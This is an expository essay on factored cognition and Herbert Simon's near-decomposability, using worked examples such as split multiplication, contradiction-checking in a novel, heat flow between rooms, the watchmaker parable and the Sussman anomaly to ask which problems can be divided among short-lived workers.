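# Near-decomposability and hierarchy as conditions for factored cognition

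## Factored cognition and what it asks of a problem

Factored cognition is the proposal to solve hard problems by combining many small, mostly independent pieces of thinking, each done by someone who does not see the whole. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that was working on the idea by 2018. Division of labour is much older, and workers in a car factory don't each need to understand the entire car. Factored cognition differs in how little each contributor knows, since members of a team normally know what the team is trying to achieve. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) explain in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that a person could solve one piece of a hard physics problem without ever learning that the problem is about physics.

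### Delegating to copies of oneself

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer has fifteen minutes to answer a question. They can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but they cannot learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. They are then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy is as capable and motivated as the original and also has only fifteen minutes of subjective time, but it runs so fast that its answer arrives at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. The step can repeat, so that each copy has 100 copies of its own, and so on. In general, amplification means giving a person or a model many fast copies of itself to delegate to in this recursive way.

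Total thinking time grows quickly with each step, even though nobody in the tree thinks for longer than fifteen minutes. One step adds 25 hours of thinking. Two steps involve 10,100 copies and about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Three steps involve just over a million copies and roughly 140 working years.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* adds some mechanisms that a real version would need. Each worker receives a budget of calls to other workers and decides how much of it to pass on with each question. (The limiting case, with no bound on the number of calls, is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".) Because real people take time to answer, a worker who waited for replies would gain extra time to think. Ought prefers to have a different person take over each time an answer comes back, working from the written record. Anything the previous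 worker understood but did not write down is then lost.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, want to divide work into small steps because a developer can directly train a system only on work that some person can produce or judge, and much of the work they hope to give to AI is too large for any one person to do either. If people could do such work in small steps, models could learn the steps, many copies of a model could do the whole task, and people could supervise the reasoning itself. Ought's 2022 *Factored Cognition* primer calls this approach process-based.

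### The hypothesis and its demands

The Factored Cognition Hypothesis concerns how far the method reaches. Goldhaber and Evans formulate it loosely as the claim that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by recursively splitting them into self-contained, interpretable subtasks, each easier than the original. A cognitive task aims to provide information or answer a question, such as solving a mathematics problem or summarising a story. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing anything about the larger task. The splitting is recursive because workers keep splitting any subtask that is too big until one worker can finish each piece in the time allowed. The limit was ten minutes in Goldhaber and Evans's trial and is fifteen in Ought's essays.

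Ought also asks the question about every cognitive task. Its *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* treats the worker as a function, H. H represents a helpful person with a computer science degree and no other special knowledge, who reads a task on a terminal and has fifteen minutes to type an answer. Since all workers want to help and have the same background, the problem doesn't involve incentives or differences in skill, only algorithms. Let f(x, n) be a procedure that takes a task x and calls H at most n times. Is there a simple f such that, for every task x and every rival method g, there is some n for which f(x, n) gives a solution at least as good as g's?

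Ought concedes that this question is not yet precise, because deciding which of two solutions to a hard problem is better is itself hard, and because f might have the answers to some tasks built in. Ought also thinks it reasonable to expect that the answer is no, since a yes would imply that work that now takes a person years of learning could be done without it.

Even if the universal claim is false, the method may still work on a great many problems. The conditions a problem must meet all follow from the short time each worker has.

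A worker must be able to solve each subproblem with little context, so that they can read everything they need to know and still have time to think. Goldhaber and Evans remark that a worker may spend ten minutes just reading and understanding the description of a complex task.

The answer must also be short enough to pass on. A worker may understand subtle things about their piece of the problem, but the person who asked gets only what the worker writes down, and has to read it.

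Finally, recomposition, which means combining the answers to subproblems into an answer to the whole, must fit in one worker's budget. Someone who reads 240 words a minute can read 3,600 words in fifteen minutes. That is 36 words from each of 100 assistants, with no time left to write the questions or think about the replies. A worker can also delegate part of the recomposition, but only if that task can itself be split.

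### A product of two numbers

Arithmetic easily meets all of these requirements. Ought's taxonomy works through 351 × 5019. The worker at the top asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 and receives 1,505,700 and 250,950. The worker then asks someone to add these two numbers and 5019, which gives 1,761,669.

A more regular split shows the structure better. Take 4827 × 3516 and cut each number in the middle, so that 4827 becomes 48 hundreds and 27, and 3516 becomes 35 hundreds and 16. Then:

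4827 × 3516 = (48 × 35) × 10,000 + (48 × 16 + 27 × 35) × 100 + 27 × 16

Four workers compute the four two-digit products and return 1680, 768, 945 and 432. The worker at the top adds 16,800,000, 171,300 and 432 to get 16,971,732.

Each of the four products is a subproblem, a question that one worker receives as part of answering a larger one. Context is everything the worker receives along with the subproblem, and here the worker needs none. Whoever computes 48 × 16 doesn't need to know the other digits or that the product is part of a larger multiplication. An interface is the information that passes between two parts of a problem. Here the top worker sends each assistant four digits and each assistant returns at most four, while the assistants send nothing to one another.

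The workers don't need to communicate because the four products don't interact. Two parts of a problem interact when the right answer to one depends on the answer chosen for the other, and 48 × 16 is 768 whatever the other workers say. An error in one product makes the total wrong, but anyone can find it by redoing that product alone.

Each two-digit product splits in the same way into four products of single digits, so the tree ends in sixteen entries from the multiplication table. Longer numbers need more levels and more workers, and the additions at the top get longer. With thousands of digits, one worker could no longer do those additions in fifteen minutes, but they can be split too. Different workers can add different columns, provided that each passes a carry to the worker on the left. The columns do interact, because the correct digit in one depends on the result in the column to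 its right, but when two numbers are added, the carry is always 0 or 1.

### A novel with forty chapters

Suppose the task is to check a novel of forty 2,500-word chapters for contradictions. One reader would need about seven hours to read it. A worker with fifteen minutes can read a single chapter, but a contradiction usually involves two passages, which may be in any two chapters. The obvious subproblem is therefore a pair of chapters, and there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. Reading one pair takes about 21 minutes, which is longer than a worker has, so the pairs must be split further. Reading all of them takes about 270 hours.

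In the thought experiment this extra work matters little, because the copies are fast and two rounds of delegation supply over ten thousand of them. A worse problem is that some contradictions do not show up in any pair of chapters. Suppose Anna is two years older than her brother Tom in chapter 3, Tom turns thirty in the year of the flood in chapter 17, and Anna is twenty-nine when the flood comes in chapter 31. Any two of these statements are compatible, so only a worker who has all three can see the mistake. There are 9,880 sets of three chapters and 91,390 sets of four, and each larger set also takes longer to read. Ought's taxonomy describes the general danger, in which every worker acts sensibly on what they see, no single step looks wrong, and the failure goes unnoticed because nobody sees the whole problem.

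The usual way to avoid all this reading is to write summaries. Forty workers could each condense one chapter, and the worker at the top could compare the results. For all forty to fit into 3,600 words, each summary would have to stay under 90 words, about one word for every 28 in the chapter. A worker summarising chapter 3 has no reason to mention that the doctor signs a letter with his left hand. If the plot of chapter 31 depends on his being right-handed, the summary has left out the detail that mattered. No one knows in advance which details will matter, so a safe summary has to keep almost everything, and the interface between chapters becomes nearly as large as the chapters themselves.

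The workers' tasks also interact, which becomes clear once they start to correct what they find. The right correction to Anna's age in chapter 31 depends on whether another worker has already changed chapter 3. Two workers who each make a sensible correction can leave the book with a new contradiction.

Ought handles long texts with what it calls pointers. A worker receives a label that stands for the book, can pass the label on without reading anything, and can open it a few sentences at a time. Pointers let short-lived workers handle material too long to fit in a question, such as a list of a million items to sort. They help less with the novel, because every worker could hold a pointer to all forty chapters and still not know which page to open.

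*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a trial of this approach with film reviews. Experts read reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They backed each claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge then assessed a single step without seeing the other steps or the rest of the review. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the fuller arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, using a scoring rule that Ought tuned afterwards to keep false acceptances low.

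So judgements made without the whole text carried some information, but judges disagreed widely about the same step, and under a different scoring rule nine false claims got through. Ought traced eight of the nine partly to judges overlooking missing evidence, and three partly to ambiguous or figurative language in the quotations, which is closer to the trouble with the novel. One expert falsely claimed that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and supported this with quotations containing the words "kids" and "brats", which on their own make the claim look likely. Scattered remarks elsewhere in the review, including a mention of a college graduate, show that Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, but they were hard to condense into a quotation of about 200 characters. Ought expected larger trees of argument to help with such indirect evidence, but did not test them in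 this trial. A review has perhaps 5,000 characters, and a novel of forty chapters is more than a hundred times as long.

A better split can make checking the novel more like doing the multiplication. Workers could list every statement about each character's age, looks and whereabouts, and other workers could then compare all the entries for one character. That would probably catch the mistake about Anna, but it would miss the doctor's left hand unless someone had thought to list handedness too. Ought's taxonomy notes that a tree of workers with pointers is computationally universal, meaning that it can run any algorithm a computer can. So if a good procedure for checking novels exists, the workers can carry it out. Finding one without too much work is harder, and under the rules of factored cognition the people who look for it are also workers who work only briefly and have not read the book.

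Many problems fall between these two. Their parts affect one another only slightly, as the columns of a long addition do through their carries. Herbert Simon, the economist and early AI researcher, called systems with this property nearly decomposable. Anyone who wants to use factored cognition on a new problem has to ask whether it is more like the multiplication, where a few digits are enough to connect the parts, or the novel, where any detail in one part may matter in another.

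## Systems with strong ties inside parts and weak ties between them

In a nearly decomposable system, interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Ando and Simon (1961) worked out the mathematics in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, partly to show when economists can study one part of an economy and ignore its weak links to the rest. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that physical, biological and social systems often have this structure.

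In his paper, Simon defines a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems, which are themselves made of subsystems, down to some lowest level. No part has to give orders to any other. Cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs. Simon also counts a book as a hierarchy, because it consists of chapters, sections, paragraphs and sentences. Near-decomposability is a further property that concerns how strongly the subsystems affect one another.

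### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's main example, from the 1961 paper, is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly. Poorly insulating partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

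Simon concludes from the theory that in the short run, each part behaves approximately as if the others were absent, while in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. In the building, the aggregate is a room's average temperature. Once the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

The mathematics starts from a table, or matrix, of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The entry is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. If the table lists the cubicles room by room, the large entries all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. Simon calls such a matrix nearly decomposable.

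The smallest useful case has two rooms of two cubicles each, arranged in a row as A1, A2, B1, B2. Heat passes between the cubicles in each room at a rate of 1 per hour, and through the wall between A2 and B1 at 0.01 per hour.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Each row gives the equation for one cubicle. The temperature of A2, for example, changes by 1 × (A1 − A2) + 0.01 × (B1 − A2) degrees per hour.

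Any set of starting temperatures is a sum of four patterns, each of which shrinks at its own constant rate. These rates are the eigenvalues of the system of equations. If ε is the rate through the shared wall, they are:

0, 2, 1 + ε + √(1 + ε²) and 1 + ε − √(1 + ε²)

The pattern with rate 0 is the average temperature of the building, which never changes because no heat escapes. With ε = 0.01 the other three rates are 2, 2.01 and 0.00995. The two fast patterns are differences between cubicles in the same room, and the slow one is essentially the difference between the rooms. In the first hour, a difference inside a room shrinks by 86 per cent, while the difference between the rooms shrinks by 1 per cent and takes about 70 hours to halve.

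Because of this separation, one number per room is enough. Suppose one cubicle in room A starts at 30 degrees and the other three cubicles in the building start at 10, so the room averages are 20 and 10. Heat reaches room B sooner if the hot cubicle is beside the shared wall, so later temperatures cannot be predicted exactly from the averages alone. After three hours, however, only about 1/400 of the fast patterns remains, so the hot cubicle's starting position hardly matters. A simplified model with one temperature per room, in which the gap closes at the rate ε, gives nearly the right answer. If the shared wall lets heat through at 0.5 instead, this model fails.

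| Rate through shared wall | Slow rate | Fast rates | Gap between rooms after 3 hours, hot cubicle beside the wall | Same, hot cubicle on the far side | Prediction from room averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 2 and 2.01 | 9.66 degrees | 9.75 degrees | 9.70 degrees |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 2 and 2.62 | 2.30 degrees | 3.72 degrees | 2.23 degrees |

With the leakier 0.5 wall, the fast patterns disappear only about five times as fast as the slow one, instead of 200 times. The rooms exchange much of their heat before either has settled, so the outcome depends on which cubicle was hot. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) requires interactions at different levels to differ by orders of magnitude. Of the two walls, only the 0.01 wall meets this requirement.

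The same result holds for Markov chains, which describe something that moves at random from state to state with fixed probabilities. The matrix gives the probability of each move, and multiplying it by itself gives the probabilities after several moves. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes a matrix with two diagonal blocks of large entries and small entries elsewhere. After fairly few multiplications, the rows within each block become nearly identical, so it hardly matters where in the block the movement began. The probabilities of being in one block or the other settle down only later.

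Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, divide the process into stages and point out that the parts are independent and simple to describe over different but overlapping periods. At the start, each part is independent of the others, but a single number can't yet describe it because its internal differences are still large. In the next stage, each part is both independent and simple to describe. Later the parts affect one another noticeably, but a single number still describes each one. Factored cognition needs both properties. Workers can start without consulting one another only if their parts are independent, and a short answer can replace all of a worker's reasoning only if the rest of the problem depends on an aggregate.

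### How the error grows

In the two-room building, the simplified model assumes the gap closes at the rate ε. The true rate, 1 + ε − √(1 + ε²), is about ε − ε²/2 when ε is small. The error is about ε²/2, so halving the leak through the wall cuts the error to a quarter. The simplified rate is half a per cent too high at ε = 0.01 and 31 per cent too high at ε = 0.5.

*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) analysed the general case for systems that change at random. Courtois found that the accuracy of the approximation depends on ε, on the conditioning of the parts (how much a small disturbance changes the result for a part), and on their indecomposability (how firmly each part holds together). He also derived a way to compute estimates to order ε² from the properties of the separate parts.

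A tie between parts is weak only in comparison with the ties inside them. Suppose the partition in room A of the building passed heat at only 0.02 per hour. Temperature differences inside that room would take about 17 hours to halve, so for much of the time that the two rooms were exchanging heat, one thermometer reading would not describe the temperature throughout room A. The wall between the rooms would insulate as well as before, but it would no longer mark a clear boundary.

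The number of weak ties matters too. Simon's ε limits the size of each entry outside the blocks. *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach* (2019) instead defines ε as the largest total of these entries in any row, so it measures one state's combined ties to all the other parts. If a cubicle had a tie of 0.01 to each of a thousand cubicles in other rooms, these ties would add up to 10, ten times its tie to the neighbour in its own room. Similarly, if a task were split among a hundred workers, each part could depend very little on any one other part but heavily on the other ninety-nine together.

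### Four grades of decomposability

Schierwagen (2012) writes in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* that Simon, William Wimsatt, and William Bechtel and Robert Richardson all treat decomposability as a matter of degree. The scale runs from aggregate systems, whose behaviour is just the combined behaviour of their parts, to integrated systems, in which almost every part affects almost every other. Philosophers of science have names for four regions of this scale, and variations of the two-room building can illustrate each one.

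If the shared wall is a perfect insulator, the building is decomposable, and we can study each room alone, just as we can compute 48 × 16 without the other three products. With the wall at 0.01, the building is nearly decomposable. We can still work out each room alone, then correct for the other room using only its average.

A minimally decomposable system has recognisable parts, and each may have its own job, but what one part does depends so much on the others that studying it alone gives the wrong answer. The building with the wall at 0.5 is roughly like this. It clearly has two rooms, but the averages do not predict the result. A non-decomposable system has no parts that can be told apart by their ties. If every cubicle exchanges heat with every other at a rate of 1, all temperature differences shrink at the same rate of 4, so there is no slow pattern and any way of grouping the cubicles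 into rooms is as good as any other.

For factored cognition, the difference between minimally and nearly decomposable systems is the easiest to miss. Obvious headings, such as the chapters of a novel, show that a problem has parts, but not how much each part depends on the others. Dividing the problem under those headings will therefore look sensible even if the parts depend heavily on each other.

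The direction of ties matters as well as their strength. In long addition, carries only move left, so workers can do the columns from right to left without going back. If the leftmost column could also change the digits on the right, they might have to repeat the calculation until the digits stopped changing. Simon's building has only two-way ties, because rooms that share a wall exchange heat through it.

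### The consumption sector as a hub

Simon found an exception in one of his main examples, a table of the flows of materials and goods between industries. In the table, most industries trade heavily with only a few others, as near-decomposability requires, but consumption has strong links to most of the other sectors. Simon remarks that the notion of decomposability must change slightly to allow for this.

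Consumption is a hub variable, a single quantity or decision on which most parts depend. In the matrix it appears as one row and one column full of large entries, and no reordering will gather them all into small blocks. Suppose the tie between rooms A and B in the building is removed, and a corridor is added that exchanges heat with all four cubicles at a rate of 1. The rooms no longer share a wall, yet the temperature gap between them closes at a rate of 1 per hour, a hundred times as fast as through the old wall. Differences inside the rooms shrink only three times as fast as that, so one added part is enough to end the separation between fast and slow changes.

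Fixing the hub variable can restore near-decomposability. If a thermostat holds the corridor at a constant 20 degrees, room A no longer affects room B. In a divided task, the equivalent is to settle the shared decision first and give it to every worker as context. For example, forty people who each rewrite one chapter of a novel need to use the same narrator, which a single line of instructions can specify. A hub variable is therefore much less of a problem when someone recognises it early and can state it briefly.

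However, the best value for the hub may depend on the parts. Household spending, for example, depends on the wages that the industries pay. An economist can guess total consumption, work out how each industry would respond, add up the incomes and then correct the guess. This takes several rounds, and every correction affects all the industries at once. Choosing the narrator for the forty chapters also involves a guess. If chapter 30 doesn't work from that narrator's point of view, all forty workers may have to start again.

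### From heat to problems

Simon wrote that his theory might have relevance to other fields, but that "application would be too strong a term". Using it to judge whether a problem can be split into parts requires a substitute for heat flow.

Simon suggests measuring ties in social systems by how often people interact. That works poorly for problems, because two workers may need to exchange only one message, yet everything may depend on it. A closer counterpart to heat flow is how much the right answer to one part changes when the answer to another part changes. Someone could estimate this by changing one answer and counting how many others then need correcting, but even this measure can mislead if it is an average.

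Long addition shows how a tie that is very weak on average can still decide an answer. The carry into a column affects the carry out of it only if the two digits in that column add up to 9. With random digits this happens one time in ten, so the carry from the units column affects the carry out of the column three places to its left only one time in a thousand. Yet 3,456 + 6,543 is 9,999 and 3,456 + 6,544 is 10,000, so in this case a change of one in the units column determines whether the total reaches 10,000.

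A slightly larger flow of heat into a room makes the room slightly warmer, so ignoring a weak tie between rooms causes only a small error in predicting their temperatures. These errors can add up over time, but only gradually. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain*, a bachelor's thesis (Sonnentag, 2025), sets out a bound on this growth, in which each step adds at most an amount that depends on how badly the simplified model matches the full one. A yes-or-no answer, however, can't be slightly wrong. In the novel, the average tie between chapters 3 and 31 is weak, but the detail of the doctor's left hand alone determines whether they contradict each other.

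A tie that can change the answer can still be easy to handle, like a carry in addition, or it can be hard, like the doctor's left hand. How often a tie matters is therefore separate from how much information has to cross it (the interface width).

A more basic difficulty with the long-run proposition is that the details of a text or an argument don't even out while people work on it. One number can eventually describe a room's temperature because heat flow evens out the differences between its cubicles. But the doctor in chapter 3 is still left-handed however long the worker who read it waits before writing a summary. A short answer can therefore stand for a whole part of a problem only if there is some separate reason why the rest of the problem doesn't need the details. In multiplication, for example, the worker at the top needs only the value of 48 × 16, whatever method produced it. Similarly,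 an engineer may need only the weight of a component.

Simon notes that an outline has room for the relations between its main parts and the relations inside each part, but not for detailed relations between a small piece of one part and a small piece of another, which are likely to be lost. He thinks this is a large part of the difference between a child's drawing and a trained artist's, and he doesn't present it as a problem for his theory. A tree of workers who send summaries upwards has the same weakness.

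A hierarchy need not be nearly decomposable. Simon first claims only that "at least some kinds" of hierarchy can be approximated as nearly decomposable, but in his later summary he says without qualification that hierarchies are nearly decomposable. A novel is a hierarchy in his sense, but its chapters can depend on one another's smallest details.

Whether ties count as weak can also depend on what people are trying to do. Shpak and colleagues give an example from genetics, where a fitness landscape assigns every possible set of genes a measure of reproductive success. Biologists often picture the landscape as peaks separated by valleys, which suggests that a population would settle quickly around a nearby peak and cross to others only slowly. They found that a wide range of landscapes do show this separation of fast and slow change, at least trivially, if offspring differ from their parents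 only by single mutations and these are rare enough. The separation appears to be hard to achieve when offspring combine genes from two parents. Similarly, forty workers can each correct the spelling in one chapter of a novel without consulting one another, but they would need to consult one another to correct the dates.

### How common such systems are

If most systems are nearly decomposable, it is reasonable to hope that many hard problems are too. Simon says that "vanishingly few" of all imaginable systems have this property, and that the number shrinks as the limit on ε gets stricter. But he also holds that such systems are far from rare in nature, and that systems in which every variable is tied almost equally strongly to almost all the others are much rarer. He calls a general form of this claim the empty world hypothesis, which is that most things are only weakly connected to most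 other things.

His best evidence comes from chemistry. The covalent bonds that hold atoms together in a molecule typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds have about 10, and the van der Waals forces between molecules are weaker still. If we set ε just below the strength of a covalent bond, matter divides into molecules.

Simon also explains why such gaps arise. An atom can form only a limited number of strong bonds, and two oxygen atoms that have joined have none left over. Strong ties therefore produce small, closed groups that only weaker forces can connect. People are similarly limited, since they can hold only one conversation at a time and cannot be close friends with many others. Simon also argues from evolution that complex systems form much faster when they can grow out of stable smaller assemblies, which he illustrates with a story about two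 watchmakers.

Simon also raises the most serious doubt about his own claim. If there are important complex systems that are not hierarchic, he writes, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following all their interactions would take more memory and calculation than people have. So the world may look hierarchic partly because people notice and understand its hierarchic parts. He thinks the argument from evolution shows that real hierarchy is at least half the explanation, though it may not be all of it.

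The doubt is stronger for some of Simon's examples than for others. Chemists can measure bond energies whether or not they find molecules easy to think about, so the hierarchy of atoms and molecules is unlikely to be an illusion. Simon offers no comparable measurements for social systems. He appeals to lines of authority in organisations and to the small number of colleagues each member usually communicates with.

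In *Complex systems* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Little argues that Simon has two reasons to expect near-decomposability. Designers prefer systems they can understand and predict, and evolution builds complex things out of simpler ones. Little thinks neither reason applies to most social systems. A city has some designed parts, such as a zoning board and a system for managing schools. But crime, truancy, migration and house prices also depend on many unplanned processes that strongly affect one another. Little also points out that social parts often don't fit inside one another. A business lobby may influence both government policy and the strategy of a healthcare system without being a subsystem of either.

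In *Simon on complexity* (2013), Little adds an objection from nonlinearity. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start can lead to a very different outcome, so a weak influence from another part may grow until it dominates. Simon discussed chaos in a chapter he added to *The Sciences of the Artificial* in 1996, but Little notes that Simon did not change his position on near-decomposability. Little's example is the Arab Spring of 2011. He suggests that a broken phone chain or one leader's defection could have changed whether a city rose up, but he presents this as plausible speculation, without measurements.

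The objection has force because the original theorem concerns linear systems, in which the effects of separate causes add up. But Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, obtained similar long-run results for one kind of nonlinear model of prices, so the objection does not rule out applying the theory to every nonlinear system.

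Whether biological systems are nearly decomposable is also disputed. In 1962, Simon was arguing with the physicist Walter Elsasser, who thought that the fine structure of molecules would eventually influence a living cell at every level. Simon replied that the details that control an organism's slow development can be separated from those that control its fast metabolism. Decades later, Schierwagen argued that researchers who try to understand the brain by taking it apart have assumed near-decomposability without good grounds. He quoted the biologist Richard Levins, who around 1970 described systems whose parts have evolved together, so that the proper parts are no longer obvious. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson take the more moderate view that searching for separable parts is a useful strategy, though it sometimes rests on a false assumption about nature.

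Even if Simon is right that many natural systems are nearly decomposable, this gives only limited support to factored cognition. Natural systems have had to hold together, and living ones have had to evolve, but the questions people want answered haven't been selected in either way. Teams have also long divided up work, so people tend to notice and solve the problems that split easily. The hard problems that remain may therefore be more likely than most to have strong ties between their parts.

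## Solving problems through partial results and subgoals

Simon's story of the two watchmakers also shows how partial results make long tasks possible. Hora and Tempus both make fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning both of them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts that hold together on their own, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and makes each watch from ten of the larger ones. When he answers a call, only the assembly he is working on falls apart, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

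Simon assumes a 0.01 probability that the phone rings while either man is adding a given part, and estimates that Tempus then takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. He gets this by multiplying three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes one, which gives 1/111. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per call and Hora about five, which gives 20. Hora completes nine out of every ten assemblies he starts and Tempus only about 43 in a million, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. The product is about 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000.

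An exact calculation gives about half of Simon's figure. Let E(n) be the average number of steps it takes to add n parts in a row without a call, counting an interrupted step as a step. A watchmaker must first reach n − 1 parts and then take one more step, after which he is back at the beginning with probability p. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p × E(n), which has the solution:

E(n) = ((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

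With p = 0.01, Tempus needs E(1000), which is about 2,316,000 steps. Hora needs 111 × E(10), or about 1,174 steps, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

The difference arises because Simon counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts. That is about right for attempts interrupted by a phone call, but nine in ten attempts use all ten parts. At five parts per attempt, Hora would finish a watch in about 614 steps, although he needs 1,110 even without interruptions. Simon warns against taking his numerical estimate seriously when applied to evolution, and his argument still holds if the estimate is halved.

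The saving depends heavily on how often the phone rings.

| Chance of a call per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 0.01 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |

Hora's method takes a little extra work, because he has to join the pieces, so it is worthwhile only if a run of 1,000 steps is likely to be interrupted. In factored cognition, a long run is certain to be interrupted, because each worker has only a few minutes. The counterpart of a stable subassembly is a written answer that remains usable after the worker has left.

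### Local checks

Both watchmakers know when the phone has rung, but people often make mistakes without noticing. Suppose nobody calls, but a watchmaker has a 1 per cent chance of fitting each part badly and can find out only by finishing the watch and seeing whether it runs. If it doesn't, he has to scrap it. Hora's method is then worse than Tempus's, because it involves 1,110 chances to make a mistake instead of 1,000.

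| Method | Average steps per working watch |
|---|---|
| Tempus, testing only the finished watch | 23 million |
| Hora, testing only the finished watch | 78 million |
| Hora, testing each of the 111 assemblies | 1,227 |

The subassemblies help Hora only if he can tell whether each one is right. A local check is a test that shows whether one part is right before the others are finished. Undetected mistakes are also a problem in long chains of reasoning, which is why the language models that completed a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle voted on every move.

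Simon's example of a safe separates the effect of the check from the effect of the division into parts. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 10^20 combinations, and a thief trying them blindly would need about 5 × 10^19 tries to open it. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can find each setting separately in about 50 tries and open the safe in about 500.

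Without the clicks, dividing the dials among ten workers gains nothing. Each worker could choose a setting for one dial but would never learn whether it was right, so together they would still have to try about 5 × 10^19 combinations. Arranging the workers in a tree, with supervisors for groups of dials, would not reduce this number, but a click when a group of dials was set correctly would.

| When the safe gives a signal | Average number of tries |
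|---|---|
| Only when all ten dials are right | 5 × 10^19 |
| When either half, of five dials, is right | 10 billion |
| When any of the five pairs is right | 25,000 |
| When any single dial is right | 500 |

The check must also reject most wrong answers. If each dial clicked at ten settings and only one of them was correct, the thief would still have 10 billion combinations to try after listening to every dial.

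The product 48 × 16 has a perfect local check, since anyone can redo the multiplication. An editor can check the grammar in chapter 31 of the novel by reading that chapter, but can't determine from the chapter alone whether Anna's age in it is right.

Simon thinks that people solve problems by selective trial and error, guided by signs of progress. Someone looking for a proof tries various transformations of the axioms, continues with those that seem to lead towards the theorem and abandons the rest. A partial result that is recognisably closer to the goal serves as a stable subassembly. Simon adds that experience also makes the search selective, because a person who has solved a similar problem can start with whatever worked before.

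He expects the watchmaker example to understate the saving in evolution, because the watchmakers' parts always come together in the right order. The safe example may overstate it, because it treats every arrangement of the parts as equally likely.

### Subgoals that stay solved

Simon and Allen Newell turned this account of problem solving into a procedure called means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver, a program they developed from the late 1950s. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an action, or operator, that reduces it. If the operator has a condition that does not yet hold, the program makes that condition a new subgoal and deals with it in the same way. Suppose a robot is in room 1 and the goal is for it to be in room 2. The difference is the robot's location, and walking through the door would remove that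 difference. If the door is shut, opening it becomes the subgoal.

Work on one subgoal may undo another. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, explains that means-ends analysis works only if the subgoals can be ordered so that the program can satisfy each one without violating those it has already satisfied. He calls such subgoals serialisable, and subgoals with no such order non-serialisable. In 1987 he also defined subgoals as independent if each move changes the distance to only one of them.

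Variations on the clicking safe illustrate all three classes. In Simon's version the dials are independent, so ten workers can set them at the same time. Suppose instead that turning a dial also turns every dial to its right. The dials are still serialisable, because workers can set them one after another from left to right in about 500 tries. In the opposite order, each worker would undo the previous workers' settings. If the dials stand in a ring and turning one also turns its two neighbours, no order works, because once nine dials are right, any turn that moves the tenth disturbs two that were already correct.

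The Sussman anomaly is the best-known small example of subgoals that interfere with each other. It is named after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER planned how to stack toy blocks. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The two obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C".

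If the robot starts with "A on B", it first moves C to the table to free A, and then puts A on B. This satisfies the subgoal, but B cannot go onto C with A on top of it. The robot has to take A off again, put B on C, and put A back on B, for a total of five moves.

If the robot starts with "B on C", it needs only one move, because both blocks are free. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. The robot then has to put B back on the table, move C to the table, put B on C again and put A on B, bringing the total to five moves here too.

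In the shortest solution, the robot moves C to the table, puts B on C, and then puts A on B. The first move prepares for "A on B", the second satisfies "B on C", and the third completes "A on B", so the work on the two subgoals is interleaved. A worker whose only task was to get B onto C would have no reason to move C first. They would put B on C in a single move, which fully solves their subgoal but would have to be undone to reach the overall goal.

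Korf argues that this interaction comes from the choice of subgoals, not from the blocks themselves. If someone adds the subgoal "C on the table" and puts it first, the General Problem Solver can build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything. Many divided tasks may also fail because a subgoal is missing, which makes the pieces seem too entangled to solve separately.

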